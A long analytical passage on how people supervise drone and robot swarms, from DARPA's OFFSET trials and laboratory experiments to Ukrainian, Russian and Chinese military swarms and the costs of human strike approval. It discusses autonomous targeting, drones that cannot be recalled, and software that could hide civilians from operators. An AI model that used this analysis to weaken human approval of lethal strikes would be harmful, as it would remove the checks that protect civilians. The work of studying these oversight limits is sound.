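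The number of robots still matters when they need individual help. If each of 100 robots has one problem an hour that takes the commander a minute to fix, the commander has 100 minutes of work every hour. If the robots solve nine out of ten problems themselves, the commander has only 10 minutes of work. That average could be misleading, because high wind or a network failure can affect many robots at once.

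The commander also relied on other people. On the Raytheon team, people watched for safety and changed batteries, and a team member told the commander which plays to use. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five human roles in another OFFSET swarm, including a health engineer and field support staff. In that team, the "swarm commander" planned the mission but did not control the swarm directly. A fair count of people per robot would include everyone whose absence would stop the mission.

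### Errors the trials did not measure

DARPA used printed square codes to represent civilians, enemies, bombs and other objects in the trials. A drone only had to read the code, and software looked up its meaning, so the trials did not test whether the swarm could tell a fighter from a civilian. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real image recognition would probably make more mistakes and could increase the commander's workload.

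Checking those mistakes by eye would have been difficult. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network had too little capacity. Inside buildings, the robots lost contact altogether.

The amount of information was also a problem. Williamson and colleagues report that one run of the Northrop Grumman swarm found more than 600 coded objects in its first 20 minutes, or about one every two seconds. No one could examine objects properly at that rate, so software would have to decide which ones a person saw. The operator might never know if the software wrongly hid a civilian from them.

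The workload study also did not count supervision errors, so it has no figures for how many faults the commanders missed, how long they took to notice the others or how often they gave a wrong order. Overload makes such errors more likely, but people also miss things when they are not overloaded, and a commander who has not noticed a fault may even have a low workload score. The study therefore supports the claim that two expert users could keep a large swarm busy without long periods of overload, but it does not show that they controlled it with few errors.

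### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon now wants to make swarms even simpler to command, with plain language replacing menus and programming. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a contest worth up to $100 million to build an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". Jamison (2026), in *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*, reports that the software should turn a commander's speech, text or touch into coordinated action by many kinds of vehicle.

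ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the contest's rounds get harder and that companies that fail a round are eliminated. Evaluators test the entries live and assess whether they reduce the operator's workload and work with different vehicles. The best companies can go straight to contracts for large-scale use. Richman (2026) reports in *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* that Google was chosen to advance but withdrew after an internal audit.

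The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) described a six-month contest. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when it ends, according to ExecutiveGov. Until then, outsiders cannot judge whether the orchestrator reduces workload or errors. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* questions whether voice commands will save time or add another layer between the commander and the drones.

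At least two entries included an OpenAI language model. People familiar with the plans told the Los Angeles Times that the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in targeting. Those two functions may be hard to separate. If a commander says "follow the truck by the gate" and there are two trucks, the model has to either choose one or prompt the commander to clarify.

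### When an order has two meanings

An ambiguous order could cause a judgement error even if the software transcribes every word correctly. "Cover the school" might mean filming the building, protecting it or being ready to fire at it. If the software selects the wrong meaning, every drone that receives the instruction may carry it out perfectly, and none would report a fault. One wrong input would become a shared error, as with the misplaced centre of the Orlando light show.

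OFFSET offers some evidence on misread orders, though from gestures instead of free speech. Williamson and colleagues found that their software almost always recognised the main operator's gestures, because they had trained it on that person's drawing. With other users, it often chose the wrong command or none at all. People who talked with their hands could set off commands by accident. One user drew in the wrong place, which put a play at their own feet.

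On the team's map interface, the operator could catch such mistakes before any robot moved, because the software replaced the drawing with an icon that the operator could move or erase before pressing "Execute Now". In the augmented-reality headset, however, the software carried out a recognised gesture immediately, with default settings.

An orchestrator could do the same by showing the chosen building, drones and action and waiting for approval. In the earlier example, if this added ten seconds per play, the limit would fall from 105 drones to 80. Automation bias could also weaken the check, because a commander who has approved 50 correct translations may hardly look at the next one. It would make sense to ask for confirmation only when an order has more than one plausible meaning or a mistake would be serious, but the software would then have to recognise the ambiguity.

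A contest scored on workload could miss this problem entirely, because a commander's workload stays low if they never learn that the software misread an order. A better test would include deliberately ambiguous orders and count how often the software asked for clarification, guessed correctly or sent the drones to do the wrong thing.

Investigators would also need a record of what the commander said, how the software interpreted it and what the commander saw before approving that interpretation. Such records can be incomplete. When two commanders shared the OFFSET swarm on 18 November, the log did not record which of them had given each order.

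## Laboratory comparisons of manual, shared and automatic swarm control

Unlike the OFFSET trials, a laboratory experiment can repeat one mission with the same robots and change only how much the person does. But these experiments were less realistic, because nearly all the robots were simulated and most of the operators were students or people recruited online.

### Noticing that a drone has gone

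A person on the loop has to notice a fault before they can respond to it. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people notice faults when swarm size keeps changing, as it does when drones fail or join a mission. The 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of red, blue, green and yellow drones flocking across a map. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. At the end of the clip, participants named the missing drone's colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

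In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. The researchers compared each result with results from clips showing a swarm of the same size that had not just grown or shrunk.

Adding or removing two or four drones made no clear difference to accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. People generally rated a swarm as more demanding if it had just shrunk to its present size, and as less demanding if it had just grown to it. With changes of eight or more, these differences faded, and accuracy began to fall after increases and rise after decreases. An operator who suddenly has 20 drones to watch instead of 8 may therefore miss more at first than one who has been watching 20 all along.

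Hunt and colleagues think that the effort of following a larger swarm carries over into the next clip. A simpler explanation is that people adjust their last rating instead of rating each clip independently, so someone who has just answered 6 for 20 drones answers 5 or 6 for 18. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also had few participants, and the researchers plotted averages with standard errors but reported no significance tests.

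The participants did not control anything, so the study covers only one part of supervision. In practice, software could flag most vanished drones automatically. Operators are more likely to be needed for faults that software does not flag, such as a drone accurately following the wrong path, and these are probably harder to see than a disappearing dot.

### Steering 25 agents through one helper

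*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) compared two degrees of autonomy. Its 24 participants, mostly from a university, wore virtual-reality headsets and had 90 seconds to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. The agents followed flocking rules and could be influenced only through a helper, which they moved away from as sheep move away from a dog. In one condition, participants steered the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed a button to make it circle left, circle right, drive the flock or stop, and software computed its path.

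To drive the flock, the software finds the flock's centre *C* and the distance *R* from there to the outermost member. It then sends the helper to a point behind the flock:

Target = *C* − (*R* + *d*) · *u*

Here *u* is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the flock's centre towards the pen, and *d* is a safety margin. If *R* is 4 metres and *d* is 2 metres, the helper heads for a point 6 metres behind the centre. The software keeps recalculating this point so that the helper stays outside the flock rather than running through and scattering it. A single straggler can shift the calculated centre, so the researchers set the software to ignore groups of one or two.

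Participants penned about 20 agents with the ready-made manoeuvres and about 10 with the joystick, a difference far too large and consistent to be due to chance. The manoeuvres also reduced their average workload rating from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the manoeuvres were also less affected when the flock broke up easily, but their data do not establish this. Participants penned fewer agents from loose flocks in both conditions, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between the two.

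Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, and one explained that they liked to have control at all times. Fourteen wanted a hybrid, which the experiment did not include, that would let them take over from the manoeuvres or adjust them.

The experiment also had no condition in which software chose the manoeuvres. Such a condition would have been feasible, since published models of herding already alternate between collecting strays and driving the group. If such a program had penned 23 agents, leaving the choice to a person would have meant three fewer penned, whereas if it had penned 12, the person would have added eight. The results are good evidence that automating the helper's movements was useful, but they don't show whether it was useful to have a person choose the manoeuvres.

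### Two tests of whether a combination helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) name two comparisons in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. "Human augmentation" means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. "Human–AI synergy" means that the two together do better than either does alone.

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people helped by an AI did better than people alone on both tasks, but better than the AI alone on only one. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

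The 55 and 69 per cent figures alone show that AI made people more accurate, but not that leaving the people out would have worked better still. Many claims for combined control rest on this weaker test, which compares it only with manual control. They include the estimates that compare guided Ukrainian strike drones only with hand-flown ones. A comparison can also omit manual control. Hunt, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming*, expected people and swarms together to do better than either fully manual or fully automatic control, but their demonstration compared the team only with the swarm alone, and they published no scores.

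The weaker test is the right one when software is not allowed to act alone. If a person must approve every strike, for example, the question is whether the software helps that person decide and act well. The stricter test matters more for a search that a swarm could carry out unsupervised, because the operator might be making the result worse.

### When operators did worse than no operator

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) describes an early experiment in which 32 people, mostly students, controlled 50 to 200 simulated robots. Objects appeared at random on a map, and robots had to get close enough to collect information from them before it decayed. The robots also had to stay in radio contact with a base. After 25 minutes of training, each person ran seven five-minute missions.

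Some participants selected groups of robots with the mouse and gave them orders such as stop, spread out or go to a point. Others placed virtual beacons, which gave an order to any robot that came near. The researchers also ran the missions with five automatic methods. In the simplest, the robots wandered at random, as they would have if an operator had given no orders.

The table shows the share of all available information that swarms of 100 robots collected. The experienced operator had helped develop the system, and each of their scores comes from a single mission.

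| Map | Participants selecting groups | Random wandering | Best automatic method | One experienced operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49% | 64% | 75% | 72% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 44% | 53% | 64% |
| Cluttered | 36% | 34% | 60% | Not tested |
| Structured, with corridors and rooms | 35% | 29% | 42% | 60% |
| Cluttered and structured, unknown in advance | 37% | 35% | 61% | 50% |

On the open map, the average participant would have done better by giving the swarm no commands. On every map, participants who used beacons did worse than those who selected groups.

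Obstacles lowered the score of random wandering more than the scores of human operators. Between the open map and the structured one, random wandering's score fell by 55 per cent, while that of participants selecting groups fell by 28 per cent. Kolling and colleagues conclude that people adapted better to complex surroundings, which is fair, but only in the sense that their scores fell less. On the last three maps, their scores did not differ significantly from those of the two simplest automatic methods, and the best automatic method outscored them on all five maps.

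However, the comparison was uneven because four of the five automatic methods sent robots towards any object they detected, which the participants' robots could not do by themselves. Copying that behaviour with beacons would have taken about 225 actions per mission, but beacon users gave an average of 39 orders and people selecting groups gave 56. No condition combined automatic seeking with a person's overview of the map, although the researchers thought this might offer the advantages of both.

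The experienced operator beat the best automatic average on two maps, which is another reason not to dismiss human operators. One mission per map is too few to tell skill from luck, but 25 minutes of training may well have been too little to show what people can do.

Larger swarms were harder for people to control, even when the swarms were no more capable. The researchers made each robot weaker as the number rose, to keep the swarm's total ability roughly constant. On the cluttered and structured maps, the automatic methods did about equally well with 50 and 200 robots. The participants' score fell from 37 per cent with 50 robots to 31 per cent with 200 when they selected groups, and from 39 to 27 per cent when they used beacons. They did not give more orders to the larger swarms, but each order affected more robots, with less precision.

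### Handing control back and forth

Nam, Li and colleagues (2018) compared manual, automatic and mixed control in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*. Twenty people with no experience of controlling swarms had five minutes per trial to find 100 hidden targets with 32 simulated robots. In the manual condition, the person chose the swarm's heading, and in the automatic condition, a search algorithm did. In the mixed condition, control could switch between the person and the algorithm at any time. If the swarm found three targets or fewer in 15 seconds, the screen showed a warning. After ten more seconds of poor results, the system recommended a switch. If the person did not respond within another ten seconds, the system made the switch itself, though the person could reverse it.

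People controlling the swarm alone found an average of 74.3 targets, the algorithm alone found 55.6, and shared control found 66.4. The shared-control average is close to 65, the midpoint between the other two. Randomly assigning control to the person half the time and the algorithm the other half might have done about as well, so there is little evidence that control switched at the right moments.

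The switching rule may explain this, because it reacted to recent results without estimating who would do better next. A person who finds 74.3 targets in five minutes averages 3.7 every 15 seconds, barely above the warning level, so even a good searcher would trigger warnings when crossing an empty patch. If the system then switched, it gave control of the swarm to the weaker searcher.

Mixed control did not reduce workload either, while full automation did. People trusted the automatic swarm least, rating it 2.6 on average on a scale from −10 to 10, compared with 4.0 for mixed control and 5.1 for manual control. These averages match the order of performance, but within trials trust was barely related to results. The average correlation ranged from −0.08 under manual control to 0.14 under automatic control, so an operator's trust in the swarm would have been a poor guide to when to take over.

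### Novices and experienced players

Real operators often have another job while the drones fly. To simulate this, Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, had players collect treasure in a virtual town while adversaries chased them. Three drones marked the player's map wherever they found people, but could not tell adversaries from passers-by. Eight of the 16 players had spent at least 1,000 hours on video games, and the researchers counted the other eight as novices.

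Each person played without drones and with four kinds of drone control. In the first three, the player drew a route for each drone, shaded areas for the drones to cover, or left the choice of area to the software. In the fourth, shared version, the software gave equal weight to the player's shaded areas and its own priorities. Players scored one point for each treasure and three for each life left.

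Novices scored highest with fully automatic drones, but only the difference from hand-drawn routes was statistically significant. They scored lower with shared control than with shading or full automation, though these differences could easily be due to chance. Experienced players did slightly better with shared control, but the overall effect of control method on their scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

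The claim that novices and experienced players respond differently rests on a separate test with a reported p-value of 0.017. But the test statistic printed beside it, 8.82 with four degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. One of the printed numbers must be wrong, so this result needs repeating before anyone uses it to design training.

The evidence that shared control reduces effort is firmer. Players gave significantly fewer commands with it than when they drew routes or shaded areas without the software's help. A player running from an adversary could stop giving orders, and the drones would still respond to what they found. This could help a busy operator even if the final score were the same.

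### The wider record on people and AI

Researchers have run far more experiments outside robotics. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

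The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse at it do so at the wrong times.

The swarm experiment by Nam and colleagues does not fit this pattern. People did better than the software, but the two combined did worse than people alone. The way they worked together may explain the difference. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. In the swarm experiment, control alternated between the person and the software, and the system could force a switch. Gains from advice that a person can ignore are therefore weak evidence for a design in which the software can take over.

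Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They went back to the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, humans and AI together did better than the stronger partner alone by 0.12, while in the other conditions they did worse by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

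The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. The combination came out 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. Explanations may help only if people can learn how often to believe them. But no experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

This objection applies only partly to the swarm experiments. The people herding agents, collecting information and searching for targets could all see their results as they worked. But they could not tell from a running score which order was a mistake, and the sessions were short.

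The original team has since repeated its analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results, about 9 per cent, included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The remaining results can show only whether people perform better with AI than without it.

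Human-AI combinations did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work this way, but only three of its experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new result as something to test in further experiments, because studies that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

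### Software that drafts and a person who checks

One swarm experiment divided the work between people and software. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 volunteers plan firefighting, rescue and repair tasks for a simulated swarm of about 40 robots at a chemical plant. Formal rules fixed which tasks had to come before others. A language model broke each task into steps, a scheduler assigned the steps to robots, and the person confirmed or corrected the result.

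Compared with planning by hand, the system raised the average quality score of the plans from 7.9 to 9.0 and cut the time non-experts needed from 101 to 48 seconds. In a separate test, removing the human check reduced planning time from 15 seconds to 2.5, but quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks fell from about 98 to 57.

These figures suggest that a person and software together did better than either alone, which would make this the best case for combined control among the swarm experiments. But the figures come from different tests, and the volunteers' study did not test the software alone. The quality score also measured how closely a plan matched one written by experts, which may favour plans that a knowledgeable person has just corrected.

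The team also tried the system on eight real robots, which completed all their tasks in a 16-by-14-metre miniature plant. Three operators supervised the robots and intervened about 50 times per ten-minute trial, so this was far from one person running a large swarm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed constant, reliable communication, so they did not test the system against link failure, the main cause of failed sorties in Jajcay's log from Ukraine.

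### From students and simulations to real missions

Small samples can hide real benefits. Suppose shared control helps three people in four and makes the fourth worse. On a test that counts only how many people improved, all the people in a group of eight must improve to reach the usual threshold of significance, and the chance of that is 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or about 10 per cent. With 24 people, at least 18 must improve, and the chance is about 61 per cent. With 50 people, the chance of detecting the benefit is about 94 per cent. Tests that also use the size of each improvement can detect such a benefit more often, but eight novices and eight experienced players are still very few.

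In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people finished 19.4 per cent faster when they steered with their bodies instead of a hand-held transmitter. The researchers detected no difference in accuracy, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because they could have missed a modest change in either direction. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) also reports that 20 people finished sooner when the controls guided them by touch while they steered a single drone in a group. Neither gain in speed shows that people made fewer errors.

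The results also depend on who operated the swarm. In *Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins*, which used some physical robots, the only operators were two of the authors. The OFFSET commanders had also helped to build their system. Developers probably perform better than ordinary users because they know what the system can do, while students with a few minutes of practice probably perform worse than trained crews.

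Results may also depend on whether operators are local or remote, so a single average for all of them could hide a large difference. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) compared two ways of assigning robot failures to people, who had a fixed time to resolve each one. Local operators succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time with both methods. Remote operators succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time with random assignment and 55 per cent with the better method.

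Simulation adds another problem, which roboticists call the reality gap. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* explains that even small inaccuracies in a model can make physical robots behave differently from simulated ones. *Towards applied swarm robotics* concludes that simulation-only studies give limited insight into whether a system will work with real robots.

This bias can favor either automatic or manual control. Automatic methods have an advantage when their designers know the rules of the simulated world, but Kolling and colleagues note that real missions may change unexpectedly. The herding software of Yadav and colleagues had access to every agent's position and worked on a flat field without obstacles. Simulations favor manual control when they leave out delay and jamming. The herding game had no delay between the joystick and the helper, so the gap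 between 10 and 20 agents might have been wider with a slow link.

Most of these experiments measured output, such as targets found or agents penned, instead of counting errors by type. A low score might come from slow orders, badly chosen areas or robots getting in each other's way. No operator in the swarm experiments had to decide whether to attack someone, so the experiments offer no direct evidence about errors in that decision.

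The laboratory comparisons were also too short to measure rare failures. The 32 participants in the 2013 study flew 224 missions. Even if none of those missions had included a serious mistake, the true rate could still have been about 1 in 75. To compare control arrangements for errors, researchers would need to plant faults, such as a lost link, a false target or an outdated map. They could then run the same mission with trained operators alone, software alone and the two together, and count how often each arrangement caught each fault.

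## Military swarms in Ukraine, Russia and China

Unlike the volunteers in the laboratory, operators of military swarms may have to decide whether to attack someone. Because the drones divide the work among themselves, one decision can set off several strikes. Outsiders know little about how often these decisions go wrong, because the available figures come from battlefield reports, manufacturers' claims and state media, not independent tests.

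Even the largest set of combat figures does not separate swarms from other drones. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) cites a battlefield report in which Ukraine's drone forces count 435,700 strike missions and 188,145 targets hit between September and November 2026. That is about 43 targets per 100 missions, but it isn't a hit rate, because one mission may hit two targets and one target may take several missions.

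### Ukrainian drones that wait for a target

Pasika, a system from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, handles communications, navigation and route planning for FPV drones. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article in The Straits Times, the drones navigate on their own to a predefined area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. People therefore still choose the area and the targets, while the software flies the drones there and keeps them circling.

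A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud says Pasika is highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might move too fast for individual drones to stop. This is one user's battlefield report, with no count of misses or wrong targets. If Pasika works as described, a waiting drone that loses its link should be wasted rather than strike the wrong target, because it has not yet been given one.

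Ukrainian cargo drones divide the work between operator and software differently. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The operator flies each drone by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but not how many drones it flew or lost, so the increase may just reflect more flights. The manual stage limits how many drones one operator can handle. If each drone needs two minutes of manual flying, the arrivals of ten drones have to be spread over at least 20 minutes.

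Swarmer, another Ukrainian developer, gives software a larger role in the attack. The Straits Times describes a group of one scout and two bombers under a single operator. The group reportedly had its first success in September 2025. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attack it automatically. If the operator picks the wrong building, both bombers are given the wrong target.

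The company also claims much larger figures, including tests of swarms of up to 25 drones. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) relays its claims of up to 690 drones in one swarm and more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. But she writes that Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months bringing its system into operational use on small drones, starting with groups of ten or more. The mission total does not show how many flights involved a group, and the company has given no error rate with it.

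Serhii Kupriienko, who runs Swarmer's global business, defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about the others and can decide without a leader. Losing one drone therefore does not disable the rest. But sharing information this way could also spread a false report to every drone at once. When an interviewer asked whether one drone's mistake could set off a chain of wrong decisions, he agreed that mistakes were possible. He said that Swarmer tests to reduce the error rate and trace every error to its cause.

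Kupriienko also says that a person can intervene when a single drone goes wrong but cannot do so with a swarm. If he is right, a person watching a swarm attack is out of the loop.

### How one V2U can mislead the next

The Russian V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and then dives onto a target. People choose where to send it and load its maps and recognition software. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, the drone can then search for and select targets by itself. Battlefield reports describe groups of two to about seven drones.

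The drones' wings have different colours, which The Straits Times says indicate the order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead its followers to do the same.

Suppose three drones have to attack a rocket launcher, a truck and a tent, in that order. The second loses sight of the first in smoke and acts as if it were in front, so it dives at the launcher, which the first is already attacking. The third then moves up to the truck, and no drone attacks the tent. After the second drone loses sight of the first, every drone follows its rule correctly. If each of the six followers in a group of seven has a 5 per cent chance of losing sight of its predecessor (an invented figure), the chance that at least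 one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26 per cent.

That mistake wastes drones, but the backup rule could do more harm. If each drone hits half the time, at least one of three drones attacking in turn will hit with a probability of 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5 per cent. The rule makes the group more likely to hit a launcher, but it equally raises the chance of hitting a bus that the software has mistaken for one.

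CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* infers from images that the drones may recognise each other by their coloured wing markings, but says it cannot confirm this.

The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays a report by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert who has inspected captured V2Us. He said seven drones formed a circle and then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. CSIS adds that the drones had left a planned mission to make the attack.

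Long War Journal offers two explanations if the targets were civilian and the drones chose them. The software may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, which would be a judgement error by the machine. Or its developers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them, in which case the drones worked as intended. But a person may instead have chosen the targets at Velykyi Burluk. V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still carried modems, and an operator could fly such a drone by hand over a mobile network.

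Later models rule out that possibility. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system. Ukrainian jammers therefore have no control signal to block, but nobody can call the drone back. It may also be hard to assign responsibility for a wrong strike. As of June 2025, Long War Journal could not establish which company had developed the V2U.

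### One sighting for ten drones

The Russian state corporation Rostec has tested a group of ten Supercam attack drones under one operator, according to Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026). The number of drones and the account of the test are the maker's claims, reported by Russian state media. The first drone to detect a target sends the data to the others, and software can decide the order of attack and which drone checks the damage. Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công* adds that the group attacks only after the operator confirms the target.

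The operator's confirmation is therefore the only point where a person can stop a false detection from causing ten strikes. Rostec's account gives no rate of false detections. There is also reason to wait for combat evidence, because CSIS found no confirmed use of the swarms that another Russian firm, Kronshtadt, had promoted since 2021.

Groups that rely on radio can also fail together. The Ukrainian expert Khrapchynskyi told RBC-Ukraine in May 2026 that some drones in Russian attacks work only as communication relays. If Ukrainian forces shoot the relays down, he said, the others lose their ability to manoeuvre and become much easier to destroy.

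### Recent attacks with automatic guidance

A Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows more clearly how a human choice and a machine error can combine. Kramer (2026) reports in The New York Times that a small drone crashed into a wall on its way to a petrol station and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone as guided entirely by AI. But according to The Insider, Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said that operators had sent it to that station. Software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks chose the exact target on the last stretch and failed to steer round a building.

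The software made an execution error when the drone hit the wall. Sending an armed drone to a civilian petrol station was a human decision, and better steering would only have carried it out more accurately. The attack involved one drone, so it provides no evidence about coordination between drones.

Later attacks have involved more aircraft, but the reports do not include failure rates. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance. An analyst she cites counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over the city in daylight within 48 hours. He argues that Russia is testing the drones on Ukrainian cities and judging the results from videos that residents post. If he is right, Russian developers may know how often the guidance fails, but the public sees only the strikes that someone films.

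### China's Atlas and the three vehicles

On 25 March 2026, Chinese state television showed Atlas, a system in which one person reportedly controls up to 96 drones. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes two launch vehicles with 48 fixed-wing drones each and a separate command vehicle. In the footage, the system identified an enemy command vehicle among three similar-looking targets, launched drones and hit it. The article doesn't mention an operator approving the target. It stresses that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts linked to the state.

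A single correct choice among three vehicles is weak evidence even if the footage is accurate, because a random guess would succeed one time in three. The chance of guessing correctly four times in a row is only 1 in 81. The set-up also guaranteed that one of the three was a command vehicle. On a real road there may be none, and software that picks the closest match would then pick some other vehicle.

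ITC.ua describes an earlier Chinese demonstration of a swarm of up to 200 drones, with launchers that also carry 48. Reportedly, each drone has its own algorithm, and the drones can divide up reconnaissance and strike tasks and keep working if they lose contact with the operator. These claims come from the Chinese military and a researcher at its National University of Defense Technology. The claims don't cover whether a drone will still attack if it loses contact before anyone has approved its target, which is the most important detail for judgement errors.

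### The Swedish drone that ranked its own targets

In a Swedish demonstration reported in September 2026, a drone chose its own target but depended on a map that a person had drawn, according to the headline of Amir's (2026) *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that people set the mission's limits and started it with a button. The drone then found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

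The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to the software's maker, Scaleout Systems. The test involved one drone rather than a swarm. A pilot stood by to take over, but the drone needed no radio contact to finish the mission. Under heavy jamming, the pilot could not have intervened.

Scaleout says its software can estimate distance with one ordinary camera if it knows the size of the object. An object's distance is roughly its real length multiplied by the camera's focal length and divided by its length in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 70 pixels long in the picture would be 7 × 1,000/70 = 100 metres away if it were a 7-metre armoured vehicle, but only 50 metres away if it were a 3.5-metre car. If the software mistook the car for the armoured vehicle, it would therefore also get the car's position wrong, and both errors would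 pass to any other drone that received the coordinates.

### Sixteen minutes for 96 approvals

If an operator takes 10 seconds to approve each of 96 strikes, the last approval comes after 16 minutes, and the average drone waits about eight minutes. A truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour would cover 9.6 kilometres in those 16 minutes.

If each drone attacks as soon as its strike is approved, this avoids some of the delay, but the strikes come 10 seconds apart. That defeats the purpose of a saturation attack, in which many drones arrive at once to overwhelm the defences. If the drones wait so they can attack together, the first approval is almost 16 minutes old when they strike, and a bus may have parked beside the target in the meantime.

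More approvers would also solve the problem. Sixteen people approving six strikes each could finish in one minute. That is still far fewer people than flying 96 drones separately, which could take 576 by The Straits Times' figure of up to six people per ordinary drone. The approvers would need a reliable way to avoid approving the same target twice, and enough bandwidth to see the pictures.

The groups that have fought so far are much smaller. If each approval takes 10 seconds, an operator could approve seven attacks in 70 seconds and ten in 100 seconds. Janes reported a maker's claim that, in a January 2026 test in Florida, one operator commanded three drones against three targets and authorised the strikes. Three approvals would take 30 seconds at that rate. For groups this small, approval time is a weak reason to remove human approval, unless the target is about to disappear or the link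 is down.

### Errors that each kind of approval can catch

An operator can save time by approving strikes in batches. If a batch contains ten different targets and takes 30 seconds to check, 96 strikes need ten batches and five minutes, which leaves about three seconds per target. In the Rostec test, the whole batch attacked one target, so the operator could examine it properly, but an overlooked error would have sent all ten drones to the wrong place.

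Approving an area and a time window once is faster still. The operator checks the area before launch, and the drones may then attack anything in it that matches their instructions.

| | Each strike | Batch of ten targets | Area and time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to approve 96 strikes | 16 minutes | 5 minutes | One decision before launch |
| Software marks a civilian van as military | Can catch it if the picture is clear | May catch it in a quick look | Cannot catch it |
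| Civilians are already in the area | Can catch it if they are visible | May catch it | Can catch it if someone checks first |
| A crew surrenders after launch | Can catch it before that approval | May catch it before that approval | Cannot catch it |
| A civilian arrives after approval | Only if the link still allows a cancellation | Only if the link still allows a cancellation | Cannot catch it without a link |
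| Software misses a real target | Cannot catch it from the proposals alone | Cannot catch it from the proposals alone | Cannot catch it |

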